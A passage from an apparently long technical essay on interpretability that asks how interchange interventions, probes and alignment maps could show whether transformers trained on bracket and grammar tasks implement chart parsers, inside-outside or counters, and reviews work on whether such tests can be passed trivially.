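In the last row, a probe would find a perfect chart, but that chart has no influence on the verdict. Emptying only one cell gives the same result for CKY as for this row, so we have to empty both cells to tell them apart.

Interchange interventions can do this with states from real strings. In "((()))", the cells for 1–4 and 3–6 are both empty, since neither "((()" nor "()))" is a phrase of any kind. Copying both cells into the run on "()()()" should make the network reject, although both strings are balanced. The network could also reject because the copying damaged its computation, so an experimenter should also try a swap that should turn a rejection into an acceptance. For example, the base "())(()" and the source "()()(("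 are both unbalanced, but the source has an S over 1–4. If that cell is copied into the base, CKY combines the S with the pair at 5–6 and accepts.

Another intervention tests whether the network builds long phrases from short ones. If we empty the cell for 3–4 in "()()()", the cells for 1–4 and 3–6 should also lose their S, and CKY rejects the string. If we empty 3–4 but hold 1–4 at S, CKY accepts. A network that computes each span directly from the symbols would accept in both cases, much as changing an earlier depth had no effect on the summing machine.

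A chart also contains phrases that no complete parse uses. In "(()())", the last three symbols are an X, which covers a balanced string followed by one extra closing bracket. An X is useful only after an opening bracket, but this one follows a closing bracket. CKY still enters it, because it fills each cell regardless of the rest of the string. Earley's algorithm, a chart parser that reads from left to right, enters only phrases that could follow the earlier symbols, so it leaves this X out. Emptying the cell doesn't change whether the string is accepted, so the experimenter has to read the cell's contents. If the X is missing, the network is not running CKY, but it could still be running another chart parser.

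### What CKY can do without

The network doesn't have to fill the chart's cells in a fixed order, because the causal model specifies only which cells depend on which. A transformer that fills many cells in parallel could therefore still run CKY.

So far the cells have recorded only which nonterminals are possible. If each rule has a probability, a cell can instead hold the probability of the best way to build a phrase, or the total probability of all the ways. Khalighinejad and colleagues use the name CKY for the version that finds the most probable tree. Parley (2026) notes in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* that changing the operations that combine the cells turns the summing version into the recogniser.

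Suppose the grammar rewrites S as SS with probability 1/4, as LR with probability 1/2 and as LX with probability 1/4. The other nonterminals have one rule each. A pair of brackets has probability 1/2, two pairs in a row have probability 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, and each tree for "()()()" has probability 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/128.

| What the cell for 1–6 holds for S | No change | 1–4 emptied | 1–4 and 3–6 emptied |
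|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tree exists | yes | yes | no |
| Probability of the best tree | 1/128 | 1/128 | 0 |
| Total probability of all trees | 1/64 | 1/128 | 0 |

Emptying cell 1–4 halves the total probability but leaves the best probability unchanged. So if the network's output depends on these probabilities, the same intervention that detects a chart can also show whether the network computes the total or the best probability.

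The inside-outside algorithm extends the summing version, whose totals are called inside values. The inside value for a span and nonterminal is the probability that the nonterminal generates the symbols in the span. The outside value is the probability of generating the rest of the string with that nonterminal in place of the span. The algorithm computes inside values from short spans to long, then outside values from long spans to short. To find a phrase's outside value, it multiplies the outside value of the larger phrase, the probability of the rule, and the inside value of the phrase's sibling. If the phrase could belong to several larger phrases, the algorithm adds the products.

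This second pass can fill in a missing symbol. Suppose the last symbol of "()()()" is hidden. An S over positions 5–6 could be part of either tree, and each tree contributes 1/64 to that S's outside value, for a total of 1/32. The rule S → LR passes half of that to a closing bracket at position 6. An opening bracket there gets zero, because no rule has L as its right child. The algorithm therefore predicts ")" with certainty.

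A counter would make the same prediction, so brackets are a poor test here. Inside-outside becomes useful when several symbols could fill the gap and some are more likely than others. According to Parley, *Do transformers parse while predicting the masked word?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm is optimal for this task. Given the grammar, no other method can predict a hidden symbol better on average. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) adds that Zhao and colleagues used probes and found that transformers encode the syntactic information the algorithm needs. But a network that predicts optimally may compute the same probabilities as inside-outside in another way.

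### Phrases in GPT-2

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) looked for a chart in transformers trained on artificial grammars. Their main network was a 12-layer language model with the design of GPT-2 small, trained from scratch. The grammars had seven levels, from the root down to the symbols of the string, and each rule rewrote one symbol as two or three symbols of the next level. The hardest grammar had only three symbols at each level below the root, so short stretches of a string could often belong to several kinds of phrase. Half its strings were longer than 247 symbols, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings, too many to memorise.

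Allen-Zhu and Li trained the networks only on the strings, then trained probes on the final layer to predict which nonterminal covered each position at each level of the tree. The table shows the probes' accuracy for the hardest grammar, from the smallest phrases (level 6) to the largest (level 2).

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
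| Attention uses relative distance | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Fixed, uniform attention | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Untrained | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

These probes could use the hidden states at every position. Other probes could use only those at the last position of a phrase and the positions next to it, and they also recovered the phrase's label accurately. A network that reads from left to right can't determine that a phrase is complete before its last position, so that is a natural place to store the label.

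The attention patterns are also consistent with a chart parser. To combine a phrase spanning positions 3–4 with one spanning 5–6, a chart parser needs the labels of both. If labels are stored where phrases end, attention must carry the label from position 4 to position 6. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance and found that the ends of phrases still attended unusually strongly to the ends of adjacent phrases.

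They conclude that the networks largely imitate dynamic programming, the general method of solving a problem by storing and combining the solutions to smaller problems. CKY is one example. But they consider it "nearly impossible" to identify the specific program a network follows, because exponentially many are possible. The loops can run in any order, the program can stop searching once it finds a valid split, and rules with three symbols can be broken into rules with two in many ways.

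Most of the programs that Allen-Zhu and Li count are the same algorithm for the purposes of an interchange test. Loop order and early stopping don't affect the causal model, since the cell gets the same value either way. How the program breaks up the rules does affect it. A parser for A → BCD might first combine B with C or C with D, and each choice adds a different variable that an experimenter could look for and change.

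The third row of the table poses a greater difficulty. Each attention head in that network averages over a fixed number of preceding symbols, whatever they are, so it cannot attend from one phrase end to another. Yet the probes recovered the labels from this network about as well as from the one with relative distances, so the attention pattern can't be necessary for storing the labels. The pattern may still help with prediction. The average divergence from the grammar's true next-symbol probabilities was 0.0011 with uniform attention and 0.0004 with relative distances, though it was 0.0046 for standard GPT-2, which could attend to phrase ends. Blocking the attention between phrase ends would show how much the predictions depend on it.

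The probes also covered only the phrases in the correct tree, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the backbone of the dynamic program. To find that tree, CKY has to record other phrases that fit the rules locally but aren't part of it, like the X in "(()())". Allen-Zhu and Li point out that verifying a string doesn't require them, which is true once its tree is known. The probes did not look for these other phrases, and any method that arrives at the correct tree could leave the same labels in the final layer.

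An interchange intervention on the backbone would be practical with these networks. An experimenter could choose two strings in which phrases with different labels occupy the same positions, copy the network's state at the end of one phrase into its run on the other string, and let it complete that string. An ordinary CKY program could then check whether the completion is grammatical after the phrase the state came from. Allen-Zhu and Li did not do this. They also trained each network only once, so their results don't show whether the mechanism varies with the starting weights, as it did in Wen and colleagues' bracket experiments.

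### How the levels appear in training

Parley tracked how phrase labels developed during training. The grammar had three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and each symbol could expand into two or three others. Its strings were 8 to 27 symbols long, with 1,872 possible tree shapes. The networks had to predict the last symbol of each string from the symbols before it. Parley tested them on strings in which every phrase had three parts, a shape found in only about one in 8,000 training strings.

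The networks improved in steps. Early on, they used only the last two visible symbols and could not tell whether the hidden last symbol formed a phrase with both or only with the nearer one. Later they used longer stretches of the string. Parley derived the loss to expect at each stage, and the networks' losses levelled off near these values. The table converts these losses into the number of equally likely candidates left for the hidden symbol.

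| Stage | What the network can use | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The last two visible symbols | 3.4 |
| 1b | The same two, and the fact that the final phrase has three parts | 2.0 |
| 2 | The final phrase of nine symbols | 1.4 |
| 3 | The whole string | 1.3 |

Each time the network improved, probes became able to read a new label. They could first read the label of the second-to-last group of three symbols at stage 1b, the label of the group before it at stage 2, and the label of the first nine symbols at stage 3. In fully trained networks with either six or twelve layers, probes could read the label of the first nine symbols from the middle layer onwards. In the second half of the network, probes at the final position predicted the hidden symbol more accurately with each layer.

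Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass. A three-layer network trained on strings that all had the same tree shape showed no such division. A probe after each of its layers could already make the best prediction for the stage with the same number.

The halves fit inside-outside, but they would also fit any other method that labels the phrases and then uses the labels to predict. Nor can the experiment show that the network adds up the probabilities of different trees, because Parley chose a grammar in which complete strings almost never have more than one tree, so the total probability is practically the same as the probability of the best tree. The trained network may also have kept its early local strategy alongside the later one, which these probes would not reveal.

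Parley used only probes, but the grammar is well suited to interventions because the exact probabilities are known. One could copy the middle-layer state at position 9 from one string into a run on another string whose first nine symbols have a different label. The inside-outside algorithm can be used to calculate how the probability of each possible last symbol should change, which is a much stricter test than predicting only "accept" or "reject".

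Three-layer networks never reached the final stage when the tree shapes varied, even when Parley widened them to about as many weights as the six-layer networks, trained them for about ten million steps and tried various training settings. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. That would make sense if the network has to work up the tree and back down, but a failure in training doesn't prove that no three-layer network could do the task. Six layers made training more stable, and twelve brought almost no further improvement.

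### What ambiguous grammars can rule out

Only the random-grammar experiments of Khalighinejad and colleagues used strings with many possible trees. The grammars had 20 nonterminals, and the transformers learned from the trees that CKY found for about 200,000 sentences. The researchers measured ambiguity as the average uncertainty about the tree once the sentence is known.

| Rules | Uncertainty about the tree | F1, plain transformer | F1, best modified transformer |
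|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 98.31 | 99.06 |
| 400 | 3.99 | 87.86 | 91.07 |
| 800 | 9.74 | 74.80 | 81.78 |

The best modified network used the same weights in every layer, as an algorithm repeats the same step. It also derived the tree from how a score responds to small changes in the hidden states, since CKY's tree can be obtained from its chart in a similar way. These changes helped, but the scores still fell. The networks' predicted trees were on average less probable than CKY's, so ties between equally good trees don't explain the errors.

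The decline is evidence against the networks running the version of CKY that finds the best tree, but weaker evidence against the version that sums over trees. Suppose a sentence has three trees, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the last two share a phrase that the first lacks. The total probability of that phrase is 0.6, although it isn't in the best tree. A network that computed these totals correctly and chose the most probable phrases would include it and score lower as a result. Such mismatches become more common as the number of possible trees grows. Khalighinejad and colleagues trained their networks only on the best trees, which should have favoured the best-tree version, but they didn't test which quantities the networks computed. They also note that other architectures or training objectives might do better.

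Together with the probing results, this supports the claim that transformers trained on these grammars store the labels of phrases, often where the phrases end, and attend to places from which they could combine those labels. Any algorithm that builds long phrases from short ones would need something similar, so it is reasonable to propose that the networks run such an algorithm. Even this remains a hypothesis, because neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Parley changed a label to see whether the labels of larger phrases changed with it, and a network could compute each label from the symbols without using the other labels.

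The family has its own causal model, which is less detailed than CKY's. It has variables only for the phrases in the correct tree, and each phrase's label depends on the labels of its parts. Successful swaps of those labels would support the claim about the family. To support a claim about CKY, the network would also have to keep phrases that fit into no complete tree, and switch to a second tree when the experimenter removes the first. Even then, other alignments might also pass these tests.

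### How many layers a chart needs

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but CKY can require a chain of steps as long as the string. In "((()))", each phrase depends on the one just inside it. A string of 100 brackets nested this way takes 99 rounds, even if the network fills the cells for all spans of the same length at once.

The grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Parley avoid this problem because their trees have a fixed number of levels. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed transformers by hand for grammars of this kind in which all the rules for a given nonterminal have the same length. The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels. Attention in their design depends only on position, which makes the success of the networks with fixed attention less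 surprising. They describe the design as bottom-up dynamic programming, but the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of tree shapes, whereas a chart never has to list those shapes.

If the number of levels is unlimited, a fixed number of layers is probably not enough. Jerad and colleagues explain that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise all context-free languages, or even all the languages that finite-state machines can. They therefore allow looping, which repeats a block of layers more times for longer strings, and padding, which adds blank symbols after the string. The hidden states at these extra positions can hold intermediate results. The table shows how much looping and padding their proofs use for a string of N symbols, with rough values for N = 100 that leave out constant factors.

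| Languages | Repetitions | At N = 100 | Padding symbols | At N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free languages | log N | 7 | N⁶ | 10¹² |
| Those with an unambiguous grammar | (log N)² | 44 | N³ | 10⁶ |
| Those with an unambiguous grammar that has at most one nonterminal on the right of each rule | log N | 7 | N² | 10⁴ |

The proofs show that these amounts are enough, but they don't rule out smaller ones. They apply to idealised transformers, in which each attention head averages equally over the positions with the highest score.

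For the general case, Jerad and colleagues use an algorithm other than CKY. It also has variables for phrases with a gap. For example, "((" and "))" form an S if another S fills the gap between them. Any tree can be cut at some node into pieces no more than half its size. By cutting there, the algorithm can check the pieces in parallel and halve them again in the next round, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length. The algorithm needs so much padding because the number of phrases with gaps grows with N⁴, and each can be divided in roughly N² ways.

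Interventions could distinguish the parallel algorithm from CKY. In "((()))", CKY needs the S over positions 2–5 to build the S over the whole string, so it rejects the string if that cell is emptied. The parallel algorithm still accepts, because it can put the innermost pair straight into the gap between "((" and "))". A network that recognised every context-free language could therefore fail the test for CKY and still be using a chart.

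These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them. Jerad and colleagues cite earlier proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers can recognise Dyck-2 and palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions). They trained networks on both tasks and reported the best of five runs.

| Language | Fixed layers | With looping | With looping and padding |
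|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Dyck-2 | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Palindromes | 68% | 67% | 72% |
| True Boolean formulas, operators last | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The formulas in the last row consist of true and false values, with each operator written after the values it combines. Jerad and colleagues proved that looping alone is enough for this language, and looping produced the largest gain, but the best network got a quarter of the answers wrong. These experiments did not test the construction for context-free languages in general, because the padding grew only in proportion to the length of the string. They also measured only the networks' answers, so the networks that improved may have been using neither CKY nor the parallel algorithm.

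## Whether any network can be made to pass the test

Every interchange test relies on an alignment map, a function that matches parts of a network's state to the algorithm's variables. The experimenter usually finds the map by searching for one that makes the swaps succeed. If any kind of map is allowed, the search might succeed even for a network that works nothing like the algorithm. Philosophers raised a similar problem about physical objects in general long before anyone searched for alignment maps in neural networks.

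### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam (1988), in *Representation and Reality*, argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. For example, a counter reading "(())" goes through the depths 1, 2, 1 and 0. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms keep moving, so it has four different states at four successive moments. If we map the first and third states to depth 1, the second to depth 2, and the fourth to depth 0, the rock goes through the counter's depths in the right order. John Searle (1992), in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the program's structure.

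These mappings cover only what actually happened. On "()()", the counter would have gone through 1, 0, 1 and 0, and nothing we could do to the rock counts as giving it that string instead. Requiring the right states for every possible input would exclude the rock, but not a device that merely records the symbols it reads. Every recorded string has a depth, so we can group the device's states by depth. Whenever the device reads "(", it moves from the group for one depth to the group for the next, as a counter would, although it never works out a depth.

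David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the states of an algorithm have parts. A system implements the algorithm only if it has a separate part for each of the algorithm's parts, and its parts affect one another in the same way as the algorithm's do. By this standard, the recording device does not run a stack, because no fixed part of it holds the second item. The transformers that look back for an open bracket also have no fixed part that holds the second item.

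Constructive abstraction similarly requires a separate cluster of neurons for each variable. But researchers usually translate a network's state into new coordinates before looking for these clusters, and a complicated enough translation can itself create the parts that Chalmers required.

### A map for every algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof allows any reversible translation of each layer's state, however complicated, and considers only values that swaps between real inputs can produce.

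| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The inputs are countable | One could list them one by one, as with strings of any finite length |
| No layer loses information | Two different inputs never lead to the same state in any layer |
| Every output stays reachable | In each layer, for each possible output, some state makes the network give that output without a tie |
| The algorithm fits | Each variable can have its own neuron, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, with a neuron to spare in each layer |
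| The network solves the task | It gives the right output for every input |

Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random starting weights satisfy the second assumption with probability one, if the calculations have unlimited precision.

Suppose a network reads eight brackets at once, and we want to find D, the depth after the first four, in one of its layers. The theorem's proof first recodes the layer's state so that each coordinate alone identifies the entire string. This is possible because we can list the strings and give each its own number on every coordinate. The coordinate assigned to D then determines D because it determines the string.

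The proof then deals with swaps. After a swap, D's coordinate identifies the source string and the other coordinates identify the base string. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any unused state. For example, if the base is "(()())))" and the source begins with "((((", the counter's answer after the swap is "balanced", so the map translates the mixture into an unused state from which the network answers "balanced". Such a state always exists because small changes to a state that gives this answer leave the answer unchanged, so uncountably many other states give it too.

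In effect, whoever builds the map runs the counter on every pair of strings and writes the answers into the map, which then works like Block's lookup table. The network only needs to distinguish the strings and be able to give both answers. With a different map, the same network would implement a stack or, if it had enough layers, CKY on strings of eight brackets.

Even under the fourth assumption, changing one coordinate of a layer cannot change the others in that layer. If each depth depends on the previous one, each must therefore be in a later layer than the previous depth, so a two-layer transformer cannot hold a chain of fifty depths under any map that translates each layer separately. The theorem therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that shallow transformers recompute depth instead of updating it.

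### High scores from networks that cannot do the task

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new swaps. The simplest maps assigned groups of neurons to variables, the second kind were linear maps equivalent to the rotations of distributed alignment search (DAS), and the most powerful were reversible neural networks, whose input can be recovered exactly from their output.

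One experiment used the matching task from the original DAS work, which involves two pairs of objects. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were easier to find in earlier layers. With reversible networks, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the kind of map. IIA with the most complex map was still over 80% in an untrained network.

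The results for language models were more extreme. Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi giving something away, the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet reversible networks could align the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size, and less accurately with the two smaller models after training.

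The theorem does not cover networks that cannot do the task, because translating a state and then translating it back leaves the network's answer unchanged. But every run that counted towards IIA in these experiments included a swap. After a swap, the map influences which state the network continues from, so the map can lead the network to an answer it could not have reached alone. A network can therefore score near 100% on swaps and no better than chance on ordinary inputs. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside IIA reveals this problem, but only in networks that fail at the task.

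Rotations followed the networks' abilities more closely. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while a rotation did so only in the fully trained model. Even rotations sometimes scored above the network's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the rotations may learn part of the task themselves.

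In the matching task, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object failed the test with every map. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, as it had in the original DAS work. The hidden states still contained that information, since 1.28 million inputs all produced different hidden states. A reversible network trained on 1,000 swaps reached 99% accuracy on those swaps, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55% on its own training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the network probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated map.

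Their measurements suggest why the map would have to be complicated. They compared the closest states that agreed about which pairs match with the closest states that disagreed. The disagreeing states were about twice as far apart in the raw inputs, about 20 times as far apart in the first layer, and about 45 times in the third. The network had moved inputs with the same matching pairs close together, and a map that recovers the first object has to separate them again. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues write that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem promises, but that was true only of this algorithm.

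### Allowing only rotations

The obvious remedy is to forbid complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained to use a known algorithm. The task combined three comparisons, P, Q and R, into "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm has the variables "P and Q" and "Q and R", while the other has Q and "P or R". The table gives the approximate IIA in the layer where training had placed the variables.

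| Variables the network was trained to use | Rotation, same variables | Rotation, rival variables | Reversible network, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Q, "P or R" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, but reversible networks could not. This is the best evidence for the restriction, but the comparison favours rotations. Each variable had its own group of neurons during training, which guaranteed that some rotation would be a solution. A network trained in the ordinary way may not have one.

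A rotation is still a reasonable first guess, because each layer's weighted sums can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues cite a wide range of variables that researchers have found in language models this way, and know of none in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. They do describe a clear exception in small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences. The networks used a vector's direction to store which symbol occurred and its size to store the symbol's position in the sequence.

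A stack could take the same form. Suppose each item is a tenth the size of the one below it, so that the stack "([(" has the value 1.01 along the direction for round brackets and 0.1 along the direction for square ones. A single number then encodes both the first and third items. No rotation can give them separate coordinates, so a test limited to rotations could not swap the third item alone, even though the network might use this stack perfectly.

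Allowing only linear maps can also be too weak a restriction. In the number-matching experiments of Grant and colleagues, rotations mostly favoured the program with one count over the program with two when the symbols differed, but both programs fitted under arbitrary invertible linear maps. So the restriction has to specify which linear maps are allowed, and any particular choice is hard to justify without already knowing how the network stores information. Researchers argued for years about how powerful a probe should be, and proposed limiting its capacity to memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or penalising it for the length of its description. Sutter and colleagues say that none of this settled the matter, and recommend deciding case by case.

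Philosophers have suggested other restrictions, such as allowing only natural divisions of a system, or settling what its states represent before asking what it computes. According to Geiger and colleagues, these restrictions need a justification beyond control and answers to what-if questions, because an unrestricted map already provides both.

### Directions that mislead

Even a rotation can pick out the wrong part of a network. Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a swap can change the output by activating a parallel pathway, without changing the quantity that the network normally uses. For example, suppose that in a network of three neurons, neurons 1 and 3 both hold the depth, and neuron 2 is always zero. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so neuron 1 has no effect on it. The diagonal direction between neurons 1 and 2 gives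 equal weight to both.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, depth 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Source, depth 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Base with neuron 1 swapped | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with neuron 3 swapped | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Base with the diagonal swapped | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Base with the diagonal and neuron 3 swapped | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Swapping the diagonal gives the output that the algorithm predicts for this pair and every other pair of depths. Half of the difference between the depths goes to neuron 1, where it has no effect. The other half goes to neuron 2, which is idle in every ordinary run, and the output doubles it. Neuron 3, the one the network relies on, still holds the old depth.

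Wu and colleagues (2024) answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps. According to Sutter and colleagues, they also argued that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality, as did Jørgensen and colleagues. The example supports part of the reply. The diagonal gives an experimenter complete control over the output, so it passes the interchange test as stated, but it is not where the network keeps the depth when nobody interferes.

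Swapping the diagonal and neuron 3 together catches this error, which restricting the map to rotations and testing on new strings both miss. If the diagonal and neuron 3 both held copies of the depth, the output would be 4, but it is 6. Another check is whether a swapped state resembles any that the network reaches without a swap, which would flag the 1 in neuron 2. In a large network, that check needs a threshold, because most swaps produce states that differ a little from every ordinary one, and nobody has shown where to set it.

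### Predicting what a network does next

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They consider a version of the matching task in which a system compares the first two objects, then computes the final answer directly from all four, without ever comparing the last two. One can still work out whether the last two match from the first comparison and the answer, so with an unrestricted map, the system implements the algorithm that compares both pairs. But to change the first comparison without changing the second, an experimenter has to replace the function that computes the answer as well as the value of the first comparison.

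Many people would deny that this system runs the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues reply that it does in a minimal sense, because these interventions give complete control over it. They add that a true claim of implementation can still be a poor explanation. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training. The map in the proof predicts neither, because its builder has to work out the algorithm's answer for every mixture in advance.

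Sutter and colleagues have evidence that prediction makes a difference. Their main language-model experiments tested the maps on new sentences, but the same names could appear in training and testing. When they used separate sets of names, the reversible network no longer found an alignment in the untrained model, but it still scored perfectly in the trained one, where a rotation scored reasonably well. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For instance, a model used to classify whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira.

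For a bracket network, one could fit the map on depths up to five and test it on depths from six to ten. One could also train the network briefly on a third type of bracket. If the network stores the order of the brackets separately from their types, the old map should soon work for stacks that contain the new type. Evans makes a similar point about the speaker with rules, who gains ten sentences by learning one name.

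It is unclear how new the inputs must be. In the experiment with three comparisons, reversible networks fitted both algorithms on swaps absent from their training, so success on new examples of the same kind did not distinguish between the algorithms. On inputs much further from the training data, low IIA can be uninformative too. If the network being tested fails on strings nested twelve deep, low IIA there doesn't show that it used another algorithm at depth five.

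Comparing the trained network with an untrained one, the control from the original DAS work, requires less effort. But similar scores don't show that the algorithm is absent, because the trained network may have learned it and the map may be too powerful to reveal the difference. An untrained network also isn't always a neutral baseline. The two smaller Pythia models scored lower after training than before, perhaps because training had made their hidden states more alike and so harder for a map to separate. A much higher score for the trained network is better evidence that it uses the algorithm, although a rival algorithm might show the same gap. Rivals therefore need to be tested separately with the same kind of map. Testing a network trained to use a known algorithm checks whether the map can distinguish that algorithm from its rivals.

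### Several algorithms for one network

An explanation of a network consists of the algorithm it runs and the location of each variable in the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) call an explanation "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. In their experiments, explanations were not identifiable at any stage of the process. Sutter and colleagues summarise the results as showing that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it.

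Some of this is harmless, as when a network also fits a less detailed description of its algorithm, or keeps two copies of a variable. It is a problem when two explanations fit equally well but predict different results for some intervention, as the counter and the summing machine do. The experimenter can then try that swap. Méloux and colleagues mention a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, but these help only if the competing explanations score differently on them. Two explanations that predict the same result for every intervention in the test will tie, however many swaps it contains.

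This can happen when two variables always have the same value on the tested strings. Suppose every string consists of some number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing ones. At each opening bracket, the depth equals the position. A counter stores the depth, while another procedure stores the position of the latest opening bracket. Each then requires as many closing brackets as the number it stored. If we copy the state after "((((" into a run that has read "((", both procedures predict four closing brackets. Their predictions match for every such swap, so they receive the same IIA under any map, and the procedure that stores position passes the test for a counter.

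The string "()((" distinguishes the counter from the other procedure because its depth is 2 and its latest opening bracket is at position 4. If we copy the state after this string into a run that has read "((((", the counter requires two closing brackets and the other procedure requires four. The filler symbols in Grant and colleagues' experiments similarly separated number from position.

Choosing better test strings cannot separate properties that coincide in every string. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is even at every even position and odd at every odd one. A state that seems to record whether the depth is even may record only whether the position is even. To separate the two, an experimenter has to create a combination that no string produces, for instance by copying a state from an odd position to an even one. The network might respond to such a state in a way that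 reflects neither hypothesis.

Strings that separate the rival descriptions carry the same risk if the network never saw anything like them in training. If a network was trained only on opening brackets followed by closing ones, nothing in its training required it to distinguish depth from position. On "()((", it might follow the depth, the position or neither. Consistently following one of them would be good evidence about what it stored. If it follows neither, both descriptions remain accurate for the strings it learned, and there may be no further fact about which it was using.

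## Approximate and partial implementation

Causal abstraction defines implementation as all or nothing, so a single swap with the wrong result refutes it. Trained networks rarely meet that standard. In the number-matching experiments of Grant and colleagues, even the best counting network, an LSTM, failed about one swap in a hundred. That LSTM is still plainly more like a counter than a network that ignores the count is, so it is natural to say that it "partly" or "approximately" implements a counter. Those words can mean at least five different things.

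| What holds only in part | Bracket example | An accurate statement |
|---|---|---|
| The variables | In strings that interleave round and square brackets, swaps of the round count work, but no known part of the network behaves like a square count | "The network has a variable for the round depth. We have not found one for the square depth." |
| The inputs | Swaps work unless the source begins with "()((" | "The network implements the counter on strings that do not begin with '()(('." |
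| The depth or length | Swaps work for depths up to ten | "The network implements the counter up to depth ten." |
| The reliability | 95% of swaps work, and the failures have no known pattern | "The network answered as the counter would in 95% of swaps between random strings of up to 50 brackets." |
| The detail | The network recomputes every depth from the symbols | "The network computes the depth at each position and uses it, but does not get it from the previous depth." |

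A trained network gives the same answer whenever someone repeats the same swap, so its errors don't come from chance in each run. A 95% success rate means that particular swaps fail and that nobody yet knows what they have in common. If every failure turned out to involve "()((", we could replace the rate with a statement about those strings and use it to predict the next failure.

A network that fails beyond a certain depth may still implement a different algorithm exactly. Suppose its count stops rising at ten. Eleven opening brackets followed by ten closing ones would then bring the count back to zero, so the network should accept that unbalanced string. If it does, and its other answers fit too, it exactly implements a counter capped at ten. If its answers above depth ten follow no rule, we can claim only that it implements a counter up to that depth.

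A coarser version of an algorithm must itself be a causal model. Suppose the counter records only "zero", "one" or "more". A closing bracket turns "one" into "zero", but it can turn "more" into either "one" or "more", depending on the exact depth, which the coarser model doesn't record. The model therefore has no rule for its next value, and no network can implement it exactly. A model that records every depth but omits how the network computes it is complete, because the depths alone determine the verdict.

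### How far a network is from the counter

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. An IIA score has to be compared with a baseline, which is the score for an irrelevant part of the network. In the eight-bracket example, the baseline is 56%, so an IIA of 87.5% is 72% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. In the version with a baseline of 83%, the same IIA is only 25% of the way. Accuracy on impactful swaps, where the algorithm's answer should change, needs no such adjustment.

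IIA also treats every failure alike. A more general theory measures how large each failure is. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern hoped to extend their exact account to approximate abstraction, since in most real settings the mappings between levels are only approximately correct. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, supplied the extension. Where exact abstraction requires the network's translated result to equal the counter's, the approximate version measures the distance d between the two and takes the largest one over all inputs x and all permitted interventions i:

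distance = max over x and i of d(τ(Run(L_i, x)), Run(H_ω(i), x))

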